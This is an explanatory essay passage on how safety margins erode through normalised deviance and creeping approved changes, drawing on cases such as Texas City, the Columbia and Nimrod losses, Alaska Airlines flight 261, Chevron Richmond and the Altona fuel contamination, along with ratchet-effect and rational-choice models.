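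On the morning of the accident, the level reading was 97% when the start-up resumed, well above the high alarm at 72%. For three hours operators fed liquid into the tower without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the badly calibrated transmitter read 78%, or 7.9 feet, when the liquid stood at 158 feet. A second high-level alarm had failed, instructions about where to send the liquid were muddled, and the operators were probably exhausted after weeks of 12-hour shifts. The habit of overfilling helps explain why no one stopped when the reading was near the top of the range, but it therefore did not cause the explosion by itself.

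Texas City fits the CCPS definition better than Vaughan's sequence, because nobody formally accepted the high level. The totals are also better evidence that people tolerated the departure than that it grew. The departure was less harmless than it seemed, since the unit's vent system had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, six of which put a cloud of flammable vapour at or near ground level. One of the eight, in 1994, began when operators overfilled another tower.

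AIChE's *What are your plant's critical safety control limits?* (2015) describes two similar cases involving temperature. At a California refinery, operators were supposed to shut down a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, if a reactor went above 800 °F. Temperatures had exceeded that limit before without a shutdown, and operators had come to think this was acceptable. In January 1997 the reactor and an attached pipe probably exceeded 1,400 °F. The pipe burst, killing one person and injuring 46. At a chemical plant in New Jersey, operators had struggled to control the temperature in eight of the 32 batches before a runaway reaction in April 1998 injured nine people. In some of those batches the temperature had gone off the top of the recorder's scale, so people there, as at Texas City, had become used to a condition that their instruments could not fully measure.

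### Foam strikes and fuel leaks

NASA's second shuttle loss followed a similar course to its first. Foam insulation broke off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and damaged a wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. The original specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from minor wear caused by heating. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) counts foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 of the shuttle's protective tiles. With each safe landing, NASA staff came to treat foam damage more as a repair job between flights than as a danger to the crew.

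NASA also changed how it classified foam losses. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp, a part of the tank near its attachment to the shuttle, and damaged a booster. NASA had classified every earlier loss it knew of from that spot as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant engineers had to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, and they let its deadline slip until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

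Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that she joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The report's agreement with her theory is therefore not independent support for it, although the counts of foam losses do not depend on the theory.

The third aviation case is an RAF Nimrod that exploded over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after leaking or overflowing fuel caught fire. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) draws on the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, which found that leaks had risen fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to about 40 a year. Staff saw leaks as inevitable on a large old aircraft, and nobody analysed the trend. According to FlightGlobal, a board of inquiry found that the Ministry of Defence had failed to recognise the risk fully for about two decades.

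A fourfold rise over 23 years is easy to miss from one year to the next. If the rise was steady, it was about 6% a year, which is less than one extra leak a year at first and about two near the end. If leaks occur independently, chance alone makes a yearly count of ten vary by about three and a count of 40 by about six. Comparing consecutive years would therefore have shown mostly noise, but comparing 1983 with 2006 would have shown an increase from ten leaks to 40.

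### What a run of safe outcomes can show

A safe outcome is some evidence that a departure is harmless, but it is weak evidence when the feared failure is rare. Suppose that each departure has the same probability p of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The probability that n departures in a row do no harm is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence level, set this probability to 5%:

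(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works well for large n and overstates the bound for small n, as the last row of the table shows.

| Clean record | n | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flights before Challenger's loss | 24 | 12.5% | 11.7% |
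| Shuttle flights between the two accidents | 87 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Texas City start-ups above the transmitter's range | 14 | 21% | 19% |
| Confirmed foam losses from the left bipod ramp before Columbia's last flight | 6 | 50% | 39% |

The 24 safe flights could not rule out a failure rate of one in nine. They also did little to distinguish a disaster rate of one in 100 from one in 1,000, because the chance of 24 safe flights is 79% at the first rate and 98% at the second. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss, which would have taken about five centuries at the pace it kept between the accidents.

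The choice of n matters as much as the formula. A manager who judged Columbia's foam problem by 87 safe flights was counting many on which no large piece had come off the bipod ramp. Only six flights before Columbia's last had a confirmed loss of foam from the ramp. NASA found two of those when it reviewed old pictures after the accident, so managers at the time could have counted only four. Even if half of all such losses destroyed the shuttle, it would survive four in a row one time in 16.

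The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that every departure carries the same risk. If departures grow, the early ones are weak evidence of the risk of later ones. The forecast temperature for Challenger's last launch was lower than any in the engineers' experience, so earlier flights in warmer weather were a poor guide to how the O-rings would behave.

Experience still has some value as evidence. If one overfilled start-up in three had caused an explosion, the chance of 14 such start-ups without one would have been about 0.3%, so the operators at Texas City could fairly have ruled out a risk that high. Near misses are more informative than the absence of disaster. In New Jersey, difficult batches pointed to a serious risk before there had been any explosion. A quarter of recent batches had been hard to control, and if operators had lost control of even one in ten of those,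 the plant could have expected a runaway about every 40 batches.

Vaughan found that NASA's engineers relied on analysis of the damage as well as past survival, and believed they understood the damage's limits. That makes their confidence more reasonable, but only for the conditions they had analysed. Before Columbia's loss, NASA had never tested what would happen if foam from the bipod ramp hit the leading edge of a wing.

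### Hindsight and sensible departures

Critics can object that people apply the label "normalisation of deviance" after an accident, when they already know which departure mattered. Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, compared NASA's launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the comparison is "only possible in hindsight", because someone playing Russian roulette knows they might die at any moment, and NASA's staff did not see their decisions that way.

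Vaughan's research strengthens the objection by showing that language that looks damning after the accident had not singled out the O-rings before it. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters, but Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to decide whether the remaining risk in each part was acceptable. An engineer's 1985 warning of "catastrophe" also used an official category that covered over 700 parts.

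The well-known cases are also a biased sample because nearly all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often people normalise a departure and nothing happens. In *The New Normal*, Eames, an independent process safety consultant, describes a case that ended well. Workers repainting the steel structure of a chemical plant found serious corrosion, and managers kept the plant running while engineers repeatedly reassessed the risk. They eventually added scaffolding and told operators to shut down if the wind rose above 20 mph, and the structure held. Eames considers this normalisation of deviance, though a manager there might have called it careful risk management.

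Some departures from procedure are improvements. An AIChE editorial quotes Jennifer Mize of Eastman Chemical, who lists "improvements, and innovations" alongside skipped steps and shortcuts among the deviations that can become normal practice. The psychologist James Reason calls departures that workers have to make to get the job done "necessary violations". The operators at Texas City could have argued that theirs were necessary, since their procedure did not explain how to handle the level swings that threatened the furnace.

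People can see that a departure has occurred without hindsight, though the hindsight objection is right that they cannot know in advance which departure will matter. The 50% level, the 800 °F maximum and the ban on debris were all written down before the accidents. BP could have counted the overfilled start-ups in 2004 as easily as investigators did later. Such a count would have shown engineers where the plant no longer ran as they had assumed, although it would not have predicted an explosion, and on a machine like the shuttle, which had anomalies on every mission, it would have produced a long list.

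A plant can adopt sensible departures from procedure through management of change. If someone at Texas City had proposed a higher tower level as the new procedure, the review should have considered what could go wrong at a high level as well as a low one. The operators reasoned soundly about the furnace but did not consider the top of the tower. A good change can pass such a review and become the new standard.

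NASA is the harder case because it did hold reviews, and its staff followed the rules for them. But the reviewers judged new erosion largely against erosion that NASA had already accepted. A review is a much stronger safeguard if the reviewers go back to the original requirement and ask why the part no longer meets it.

### When there is no standard to break

Normalisation of deviance also differs from permitted creep because it breaches the original requirement. Challenger's O-rings eroded, which their design did not allow for, and operators at Texas City filled a tower above the level in their instructions. Similar pressures can cause both kinds of drift, and Jens Rasmussen's model covers both. But an auditor can find and count the breaches in normalised deviance by comparing the records with the written standard, even if everyone on site has stopped noticing them.

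Normalised deviance can turn into creep of the permitted limits if the plant changes the standard to match the practice. AIChE's *Normalization of Deviation* (2014) warns against "moving the target for safe operating limits" in this way. Once managers raise a limit, running between the old value and the new one no longer counts as a departure.

Permitted creep may involve no breach at any stage, because every step is within the rules or managers have approved it. An auditor looking for violations at the example reactor would find none, even after the fourteenth half-degree step had left it unstable without its temperature controller.

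## Creeping change in which every step was approved

Engineers mostly use the term "creeping change" for changes that nobody decided to make. Goff and colleagues, at Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, call such changes "gradual, unseen and not planned". The laboratory had supported Key Programme 4, in which the British safety regulator examined how offshore oil and gas operators managed ageing installations. The regulator found that the industry lacked adequate systems for dealing with creeping change.

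Most of their offshore examples involve decay or neglect, including two conditions that nobody would have approved if asked. In one case, the refuge where workers would shelter from a fire had corroded until it could no longer carry its own weight and had to stand on blocks. In the other, a scaffolding pole stood directly in front of a nozzle meant to spray a pressure vessel during a fire.

People can also notice a change and allow it. Goff and colleagues describe offshore cranes that needed repairs to keep their rating for lifting people. Operators lowered the rating instead, which caused trouble later when they needed to take people off the rig. Goff and colleagues also warn that several changes can interact even though each has been through management of change, and that people may allow a change because nobody yet knows it is dangerous. Gyenes (2020), in *Learning from creeping changes*,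 widens the definition to cover small changes that people accept "as the new norm". One of her examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. Captains of earlier ferries could see the doors from the bridge, but a new door design put them out of sight, and nobody reviewed the risk.

Three official investigations show how permitted changes can add up to serious harm. In each case, it helps to ask what rule governed the steps, what people compared each step with, who could have seen the total change, and how that change caused physical damage.

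### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000 Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots had lost control of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that keeps the aircraft level. A jackscrew sets the stabiliser's angle by turning a steel screw inside a nut of softer aluminium bronze. The nut's threads are designed to wear, so mechanics have to grease them and periodically measure the play between screw and nut. On flight 261 the threads had worn so far that they failed.

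The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, blamed insufficient lubrication. It named two contributing factors: the airline had lengthened the intervals between lubrications and between wear checks, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved both extensions. From the airline's maintenance records, the NTSB reconstructed how the intervals had changed:

| Date | Flight hours between lubrications | Interval between wear checks | What the airline changed |
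|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 hours | First approved programme |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 hours | Lubrication at every B check instead of every other one |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) | Lubrication moved to every eighth A check |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 26 months | A check every 150 hours instead of 125 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 26 months | A check every 200 hours |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) | Lubrication every 8 months, whatever the hours flown |
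| April 2000 | 650 | 2,000 hours | FAA orders after the crash |

(A and B checks are packages of routine maintenance jobs. The larger C check includes the wear check every second time.)

The lubrication interval grew fivefold in nine years, although the first change in the table shortened it. Under a programme that the FAA authorised in 1995, Alaska needed FAA approval to lengthen a check interval by more than 10%. It could make smaller extensions on its own if it kept data to justify them. Every increase in the table was larger than 10%, so the interval did not grow through these smaller extensions, though eight 10% extensions in a row would more than double an interval. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports the board's finding that the FAA had repeatedly allowed less frequent lubrication and wear checks without good reason.

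The changes were approved with little attention to the jackscrew itself. In 1991 and 1994, the airline lengthened the interval between A checks but still lubricated the jackscrew at every eighth one, so the lubrication interval grew too. To support a longer C-check interval in April 1996, the airline studied five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40 and reviewed the unexpected defects that mechanics had written up. The study identified two other lubrication jobs that should not wait so long, and the airline gave them shorter intervals, but nobody considered the jackscrew's wear check separately. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) quotes the airline as attributing its long lubrication interval to "demonstrated reliability".

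The manufacturer's recommended lubrication interval had grown from 300–350 hours in 1964 to 600–900 hours and then to 3,600 hours or 15 months, whichever came first. The airline cited this latest recommendation for its July 1996 extension, and 2,550 hours looked cautious by comparison. The group behind the manufacturer's last increase had not considered the previous recommendation, and the design engineers did not know about the change. This group had also lengthened the C check as a package without analysing each job in it.

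Part of the 1996 increase in the wear-check interval came from a change of units. The interval rose by 15% in months, from 26 to 30, but by 49% in flight hours, because the aircraft were also flying about 29% more hours a month. The manufacturer recommended a check every 30 months or 7,200 hours, whichever came first. Alaska used the 30-month limit but not the hours limit, so its interval exceeded the recommended hours by a third.

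The airline could have compiled the NTSB's table itself, since the dates were in its records. The wear was harder to follow, because before the crash no rule required airlines to record or track the measurements. The measurements were also unreliable. In September 1997 a mechanic and an inspector found 0.040 inches of play (about 1 mm) on the aircraft that later crashed, the maximum allowed, and planned to replace the part. Three days later another team measured 0.033 inches five times in a row, and the aircraft went back into service with its next wear check up to 30 months away.

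At the normal wear rate of about 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours, that decision would have been fairly safe. The play would have grown to about 0.043 inches by the next check, and a Boeing manager testified that even at 0.080 inches the assembly would be five times as strong as it needed to be. New threads are about 0.15 inches thick. If the play roughly equals the wear, the remaining thread would wear away within one 9,550-hour interval at about 0.012 inches per 1,000 hours, twelve times the normal rate. Wear that fast suggests a nut running nearly dry, and the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, an account of the crash, notes that dried residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. At that rate, with the 1985 interval of 5,000 hours, mechanics would have measured about 0.09 inches of play at the next check, which is well over the limit but would have left some thread.

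Each extension made the other more dangerous. In 1987 mechanics lubricated the jackscrew ten times between wear checks, but after 1996 they did so fewer than four times. They had fewer chances to make up for a poor lubrication, and the damage had longer to grow before anyone measured it. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* gives the same explanation. Boeing had reason to blame maintenance because it had taken over the aircraft's manufacturer, but the NTSB reached a similar conclusion. The airline had extended the two intervals three months apart, with a separate justification for each.

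The airline also changed the jackscrew grease in 1997, but without all the signatures its own procedures required. The FAA rejected the change after the crash. The NTSB did not blame the grease in its statement of probable cause.

### Rising sulphur at Chevron Richmond

The Alaska reviewers judged new intervals against current practice or against a recommendation that had itself changed. Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, had a fixed limit and stayed within it, but a pipe still burst on 6 August 2012. Hot light gas oil, a liquid similar to diesel, escaped from the 8-inch pipe and formed a vapour cloud around 19 employees. The cloud caught fire about two minutes later. Everyone survived, six with minor injuries, and about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment over the following weeks.

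CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) attributes the rupture to sulphidation corrosion, in which sulphur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and gradually thin the pipe wall. More sulphur or a higher temperature speeds up the corrosion. In 1984 about 85% of the refinery's crude oil came from Alaska's North Slope and contained about 1% sulphur. The refinery then began to buy more foreign crude, which contained more sulphur. According to CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013), the sulphur content of the refinery's crude rose by nearly 85% between 1984 and 2012, including a 32% rise from 1998 to 1999.

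The blended crude had to stay under the unit's design limit for total sulphur, and it did. Each new type of crude also had to go through management of change, but the reviewers considered general operating problems and not sulphidation corrosion. Chevron never reviewed how the overall rise in sulphur would affect the pipes.

The design limit capped the sulphur in the feed, but the damage to this pipe also depended on other conditions that had changed. Until 1991, equipment in this part of the unit removed hydrogen sulphide, the most corrosive sulphur compound, before it could attack the pipe. The refinery then took that equipment out of service without a management-of-change review. The federal rule that requires such reviews dates from 1992. Between 1992 and 2002, the temperature of the oil leaving the column for this pipe rose from 625 °F to 680 °F. After these changes, crude with the same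 sulphur content could do more damage.

The steel's silicon content made a large difference to how fast the pipe corroded. The 52-inch length that burst contained only 0.01% silicon, and carbon steel with less than 0.10% can corrode up to 16 times as fast as steel with more. The neighbouring elbow contained 0.16% and had thinned much less, so a measurement there would have made the pipe next to it seem thicker than it was.

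Corrosion also accumulates when the sulphur content stays constant, so a cap on sulphur can slow the loss of metal but does not limit the total. The pipe wall was originally 0.322 inches thick. It lost about 33% of that thickness between 1976 and 2002, and another 57% of the original thickness near the rupture over the next ten years. The average loss rose from 0.004 inches a year to 0.018. In 2002, an engineer projecting the earlier average forward would have expected the pipe to take another 26 years to reach 0.11 inches, the minimum thickness under an industry standard's default values, but at the later rate it took about six.

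Unlike at Alaska Airlines, some people at Chevron foresaw the danger. In August 2002 an employee noticed the higher temperature, concluded that it would speed up corrosion, and recommended more inspections and possibly a better steel. An inspector then found accelerated corrosion in the length of pipe that later burst and recommended replacing it at the next shutdown, in 2007. Management praised this work as "a save". But at the 2007 shutdown the refinery replaced pipe further downstream and left this piece in place. The CSB found that over ten years managers did not carry out at least six recommendations for more inspection or better steel.

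Richmond is therefore only partly an example of approved creep. The refinery had permission for each new crude, but it had removed the hydrogen sulphide equipment without review. The CSB also concluded that Chevron had broken an industry code for piping inspection by not reviewing how the rising sulphur would affect corrosion. California's workplace safety regulator did not cite Chevron for that omission.

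### A corrosion inhibitor in aviation fuel

In December 1999 mechanics in Australia began to find a sticky black substance in the fuel systems of small aircraft. On 21 December a Cessna lost power just after take-off from Moorabbin airport in Melbourne, and its pilot landed on the grass beyond the runway. In January the aviation regulator grounded every aircraft that might have used the suspect fuel. Phelan reported in FlightGlobal that this was up to 5,000 aircraft, over half of the country's piston-engined general aviation fleet. The Independent quoted the head of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) as saying there had been no deaths or serious injuries.

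The fuel came from Mobil's Altona refinery in Melbourne. One unit there used an acid catalyst to make part of the fuel, then washed out leftover acid with caustic solution. Some acid could still reach a distillation tower and corrode it, so a contractor injected a neutralising chemical that contained ethylene diamine. Water drawn off at the tower was supposed to carry away any excess chemical.

ATSB's *Systemic Investigation into Fuel Contamination* (2001) describes how this arrangement failed. A leak and trouble with the caustic pumps weakened the wash, and more acid carried over towards the tower. The contractor set the dose of neutraliser by the acidity of water samples from the top of the tower, so it increased the dose. The water did not remove all of the extra ethylene diamine, and traces stayed in the fuel. In aircraft, the traces reacted with copper and brass to form the black substance,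 which jammed carburettor needles and clogged fuel pumps.

The contractor's rule was a feedback loop, like the temperature controller in the example reactor. When the acid increased, the contractor added neutraliser to protect the tower, as Mobil had asked. But the rule compared each dose with the acidity of the water, and nobody measured how much neutraliser ended up in the fuel. The usual quality tests could not detect it. When people became suspicious, laboratories retested the fuel and found that it met its specification. Chemists had to develop a special test to detect ethylene diamine at such low concentrations.

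The ATSB concluded that Mobil could have managed any one of the changes in the unit but had no effective way to identify their cumulative effect. Only some of the changes were approved, because others, such as the pump trouble, were unplanned. Alaska stretched two intervals over a decade, whereas at Altona several different conditions changed over a short period and caused harm in combination.

The refinery began using the neutraliser in 1991, before it had a formal management-of-change process. Staff discussed several concerns but never tested whether the water removed the ethylene diamine, and each later increase in the dose relied on the assumption that it did. The refinery may also have missed an earlier clue. After bacteria contaminated some of its aviation fuel, staff found unusually alkaline water in a storage tank and never learned why. Ethylene diamine makes water strongly alkaline,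 and the ATSB thought that following up a recommendation from that episode could have given Mobil a chance to find it.

### What accident reports cannot show

Like the well-known cases of normalised deviance, these three are a biased sample, because investigators start from an accident and don't examine the plants where similar changes did no harm. Suppose that operating limits creep at 300 out of 1,000 plants and three of those 300 have accidents, while the other 700 plants have none. Creep would then appear in every accident report, although only 1% of the plants with creep had an accident.

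A pattern across several accidents can also be a coincidence. If operating limits have crept at 90% of plants and this has no effect on risk, there is still a 73% chance (0.9³) that three unrelated accidents will all happen at such plants. The physical evidence is stronger than a pattern because wear and corrosion explain how the changes did damage. It shows that creep can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that creep usually is.

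The jackscrew case offers some clues about the harmless outcomes. After the crash, the FAA ordered inspections of the type across all airlines, which according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine found two more aircraft with severely worn nuts, both Alaska's. The airline had 34 such aircraft in August 2000. Counting the one that crashed, about three in 35 had severe wear, so most aircraft on the same schedule did not. That is still an alarming rate for a part whose failure can bring down an aircraft.

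An earlier survey by the manufacturer suggests that smaller extensions did little harm on average. In 1991, operators of the closely related DC-9 reported lubricating the jackscrew every 1,329 hours on average, well beyond the recommended 600 to 900. Their average wear rate was 0.0011 inches per 1,000 hours, close to what the designers expected. But a few parts could have been badly worn despite that average, and the NTSB had no figures for individual airlines or aircraft.

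Severe wear also occurred before Alaska adopted long intervals. In 1984 the manufacturer reported that three jackscrew assemblies had worn out in under 6,000 hours, and it blamed poor lubrication. The operators found the wear in time and replaced the parts. Rapid wear can therefore occur without long intervals, and the clearest way the intervals contributed to the crash was by leaving the wear undiscovered for longer.

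Accident reports also leave out most of the benefits of these changes, because investigators have no reason to write about a change that a company makes safely. Longer maintenance intervals keep aircraft flying and give mechanics fewer chances to reassemble something wrongly. Crude oil can make up 90% of a refinery's operating costs, so being able to buy cheaper grades is worth a great deal.

The absence of an accident also does not prove that a change was harmless. After the Richmond fire, staff at Chevron's El Segundo refinery, a near duplicate, inspected the same line, found significant thinning, and replaced the line with one made of a more resistant steel. Anyone counting safe refineries the day before the fire would have included both. In ATSB's *Release of investigation report on contaminated aviation gasoline*, the bureau's head called the scale of the Australian contamination "an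 unprecedented event anywhere in the world", so there was no record of similar events from which to estimate the odds.

A fair estimate would have to start from the changes. Researchers could take a random sample of plants, add up several years of approved changes from their management-of-change files, and measure how far each plant had moved from its design basis. They could then compare plants that had moved far with those that had hardly moved, counting accidents, thinned pipes, worn parts and any improvements.

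## Ratchet effects, or why the steps go one way

Alaska Airlines shortened its lubrication interval once, in 1987, but otherwise only lengthened it until the FAA stepped in after the crash. This pattern suggests a ratchet, a mechanism that makes moves in one direction easier or more likely than moves back. The name comes from a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way.

Unlike random drift, a ratchet moves in one direction, towards an end point that nobody has chosen. The people who approve each step might well refuse that end point if someone proposed it outright. A deliberate plan also moves in one direction, but reviewers can assess its end point before the first step. For example, a refinery might raise a furnace by 5 K a week towards a temperature that its engineers have already chosen.

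A limit can ratchet upward even when reasons to raise it and lower it are equally common. Suppose that each month a plant has a good reason either to raise a limit by 1 K or to lower it by 1 K, with equal probability. If staff make every change, after five years the limit will typically be about 8 K above or below where it started. If they make the increases but never complete the paperwork for the decreases, it will be about 30 K higher.

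### When the best setting is on the limit

Suppose each extra degree in a reactor is worth $500 a day and the temperature T may not exceed 340 K. The most profitable setting solves a two-line linear programme:

maximise 500 × T
subject to T ≤ 340.

The answer is 340 K, the limit, because profit rises in a straight line up to that point. Larger linear programmes that have a best solution also have at least one on the constraints. Economists call the extra profit from relaxing a constraint by one unit its shadow price, here $500 a day per degree.

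If the optimiser may also raise the limit by half a degree at each review, every increase adds $250 a day. The fifteenth increase is worth as much as the first, so the calculation never gives a reason to stop, though another constraint might. If the distillation column downstream can't cope with a reactor above 344 K, raising the temperature limit further is worth nothing. The $500 then becomes the value of relaxing the column's limit, so the incentive to relax a limit remains but now applies to the column.

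In real plants, profit often does not rise steadily with temperature. If side reactions spoil the product above 338 K, the best setting is below the 340 K limit, and raising the limit gains nothing. The programme also leaves out the value of margin, since it treats all temperatures up to 340 K as equally safe and anything higher as forbidden. An engineer could move the optimum to 335 K by adding a penalty of $600 a day for each degree above it, but someone would have to justify that figure.

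The same arithmetic explains why the limit rarely comes back down. When prices fall and extra heat is no longer profitable, the optimiser lowers the temperature but not the limit. Keeping the higher limit costs nothing, and it allows the plant to run hotter again when prices recover.

### Nuisance alarms and missing warnings

Staff also hear much more about a limit that is too tight than about one that is too loose. For example, suppose a reactor runs at 340 K and trips at 348 K. The control system takes one independent temperature reading a minute, and the readings scatter around 340 K with a standard deviation of 1 K. In a real upset, the temperature climbs by 1 K a minute.

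| Alarm limit | Nuisance alarms | Warning before the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 342 K | 33 a day | 6 minutes |
| 343 K | 2 a day | 5 minutes |
| 344 K | 1 every 22 days | 4 minutes |
| 345 K | 1 every 6.6 years | 3 minutes |

(Real readings a minute apart are not independent, so the true counts would be lower, but they would fall in much the same way.)

Moving the alarm from 342 to 343 K spares the operators 31 interruptions a day. It also gives them a minute less warning, which they will notice only in an upset. If upsets happen once every five years, keeping the alarm at 342 K produces about 60,000 extra nuisance alarms for each upset in which the minute matters.

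The first increase in the alarm limit is probably right, because people who hear 33 false alarms a day soon stop listening. By 344 K few false alarms remain, so the increases should stop. They start again if the setpoint creeps up. With the reactor at 341 K, an alarm at 343 K goes off 33 times a day, so the alarm limit rises with the setpoint while the trip stays at 348 K.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen points out that when several defences back each other up, breaching one has no immediate visible effect. How far one person can safely go then depends on which defences other people have already weakened. He concludes that such defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time when pressure to cut costs dominates.

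### Last year's result as this year's target

Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a Soviet factory that met or exceeded its production target got a higher one in later years. Weitzman (1980) concluded in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that, under this ratchet, a manager who looks ahead must weigh a bigger reward now against more ambitious targets later.

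A simple version of the calculation goes as follows. Each year the planner sets

new target = old target + λ × (last result − old target),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of any surplus that goes into the new target. The manager earns a bonus b for every tonne above target and discounts future income at a rate r a year. One extra tonne earns b now. It also raises next year's target by λ tonnes, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and each increase costs some later bonus. The discounted losses add up to b × λ/(λ + r), so the extra tonne is really worth only

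b × r/(λ + r).

With λ at 0.5 and r at 10%, that is a sixth of the advertised bonus, so the manager will hold back output that takes more effort than this is worth. *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect* (Hwang, 2018) distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. The ratchet principle is the practice of setting targets from past results, and the ratchet effect is the holding back that follows.

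Weitzman's planner commits to a revision rule in advance. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, object that planners usually don't, and they model a planner who can rewrite the scheme after seeing the first year's output. A productive firm then has a reason to pose as an unproductive one. To get the firm to reveal how productive it is, the planner may have to use a first-year scheme that would be a poor choice if there were no second year.

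Some evidence suggests that people do hold back. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) describes a laboratory experiment that found substantial ratchet effects, though these nearly disappeared when either workers or firms had to compete. Hwang cites a study of retail stores by Bouwens and Kroos, in which managers with good sales in the first three quarters slacked off in the fourth and then easily met the next year's target. Studies of other companies have not always found the effect.

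Holding back works against creep. A shift manager who discovers that a hotter reactor yields 3% more has a reason to keep quiet about it, so the model predicts fewer upward steps than the word "ratchet" suggests. But managers hold back only if they care about next year. A manager who expects to change jobs in December gets the full b for every extra tonne, and an optimiser that maximises today's profit never takes next year into account.

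In Hwang's model, targets follow results most closely when the boss knows least about what the plant can achieve. If the boss's uncertainty has variance τ² and the yearly results have noise variance σ², the last result gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²) in the new target. A new plant of unknown capacity is therefore more exposed to the ratchet than an old one with twenty years of figures.

The formula for λ is also symmetrical, so a bad year lowers the target as much as a good year raises it. In a true ratchet, the two responses must differ. The Japanese review *目標設定とインセンティブの関係* reports that Leone and Rock (2002) found this difference in company budgets, where targets rose more after a good result than they fell after a bad one.

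Suppose a plant makes 110 tonnes a day in good years and 90 in bad ones, with equal chances, and the company raises the next year's target by 80% of any surplus but lowers it by only 40% of any shortfall. The target will average 103.3 tonnes a day, although the plant averages 100. Its managers will therefore fall short by an average of 3.3 tonnes a day without doing anything wrong. They could try to close that gap by asking for a higher temperature limit.

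### Rasmussen's model of migration

Each mechanism so far can operate with a single manager or machine. To explain how whole organisations move towards accidents, Rasmussen drew their work as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, where work stops being safe.

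Inside the space, people vary how they do their jobs because conditions change from day to day and no instruction covers every detail. Rasmussen compared this variation to the Brownian movement of gas molecules. But management's push for lower cost moves work away from bankruptcy, and people's search for easier ways to work moves it away from overload. He thought the combined result would "very likely be a systematic migration" towards the remaining boundary. This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing where the boundary is.

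Rasmussen's example was the capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge. Besides the open bow doors, which came last, his diagram of the accident includes equipment that added weight to the ship, excess cargo and passengers, time pressure, and a transfer to a harbour with a different berth. People in separate departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to run one part of the business efficiently. None of them could easily see how the decisions combined.

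In Rasmussen's model, a safety campaign can push back against the other pressures only while it continues. A wider margin may not last either, because people adapt to it and use it up. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. He argued that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding excessive margins that erode unpredictably.

Rasmussen's theory is hard to test because its diagram has no units, so it cannot be used to predict whether a plant will take two years or fifty to reach the boundary. Rasmussen supported it with court reports on disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, which have the same bias as any other collection of accident reports. The theory is more useful for deciding what to look for at a particular plant, namely who gains from a change and who would notice the lost margin.

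### The self-torturer

Creep can happen without bad incentives or several people who don't talk to each other. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case in which one well-informed person does what seems best each week. It appears in a later collection of his work as *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994).

A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try all the settings, and then he must either stay where he is or advance by one. Each advance earns him $10,000, and he may never go back. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return it all to go back to 0.

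Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, set out the conflict as three plausible claims. With Quinn's figures they are:

1. At every setting, he would choose the next one up and the $10,000.
2. He would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1,000 with $10 million.
3. Neither preference is irrational.

Standard theories of rational choice require preferences to be transitive, so anyone who prefers C to B and B to A must also prefer C to A. If his preferences were transitive, applying claim 1 a thousand times would mean that he prefers setting 1,000 to setting 0. That contradicts claim 2, so his preferences form a loop. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual objection that someone with such preferences will pay a dollar for each of a series of computer swaps and end up with the computer he started with.

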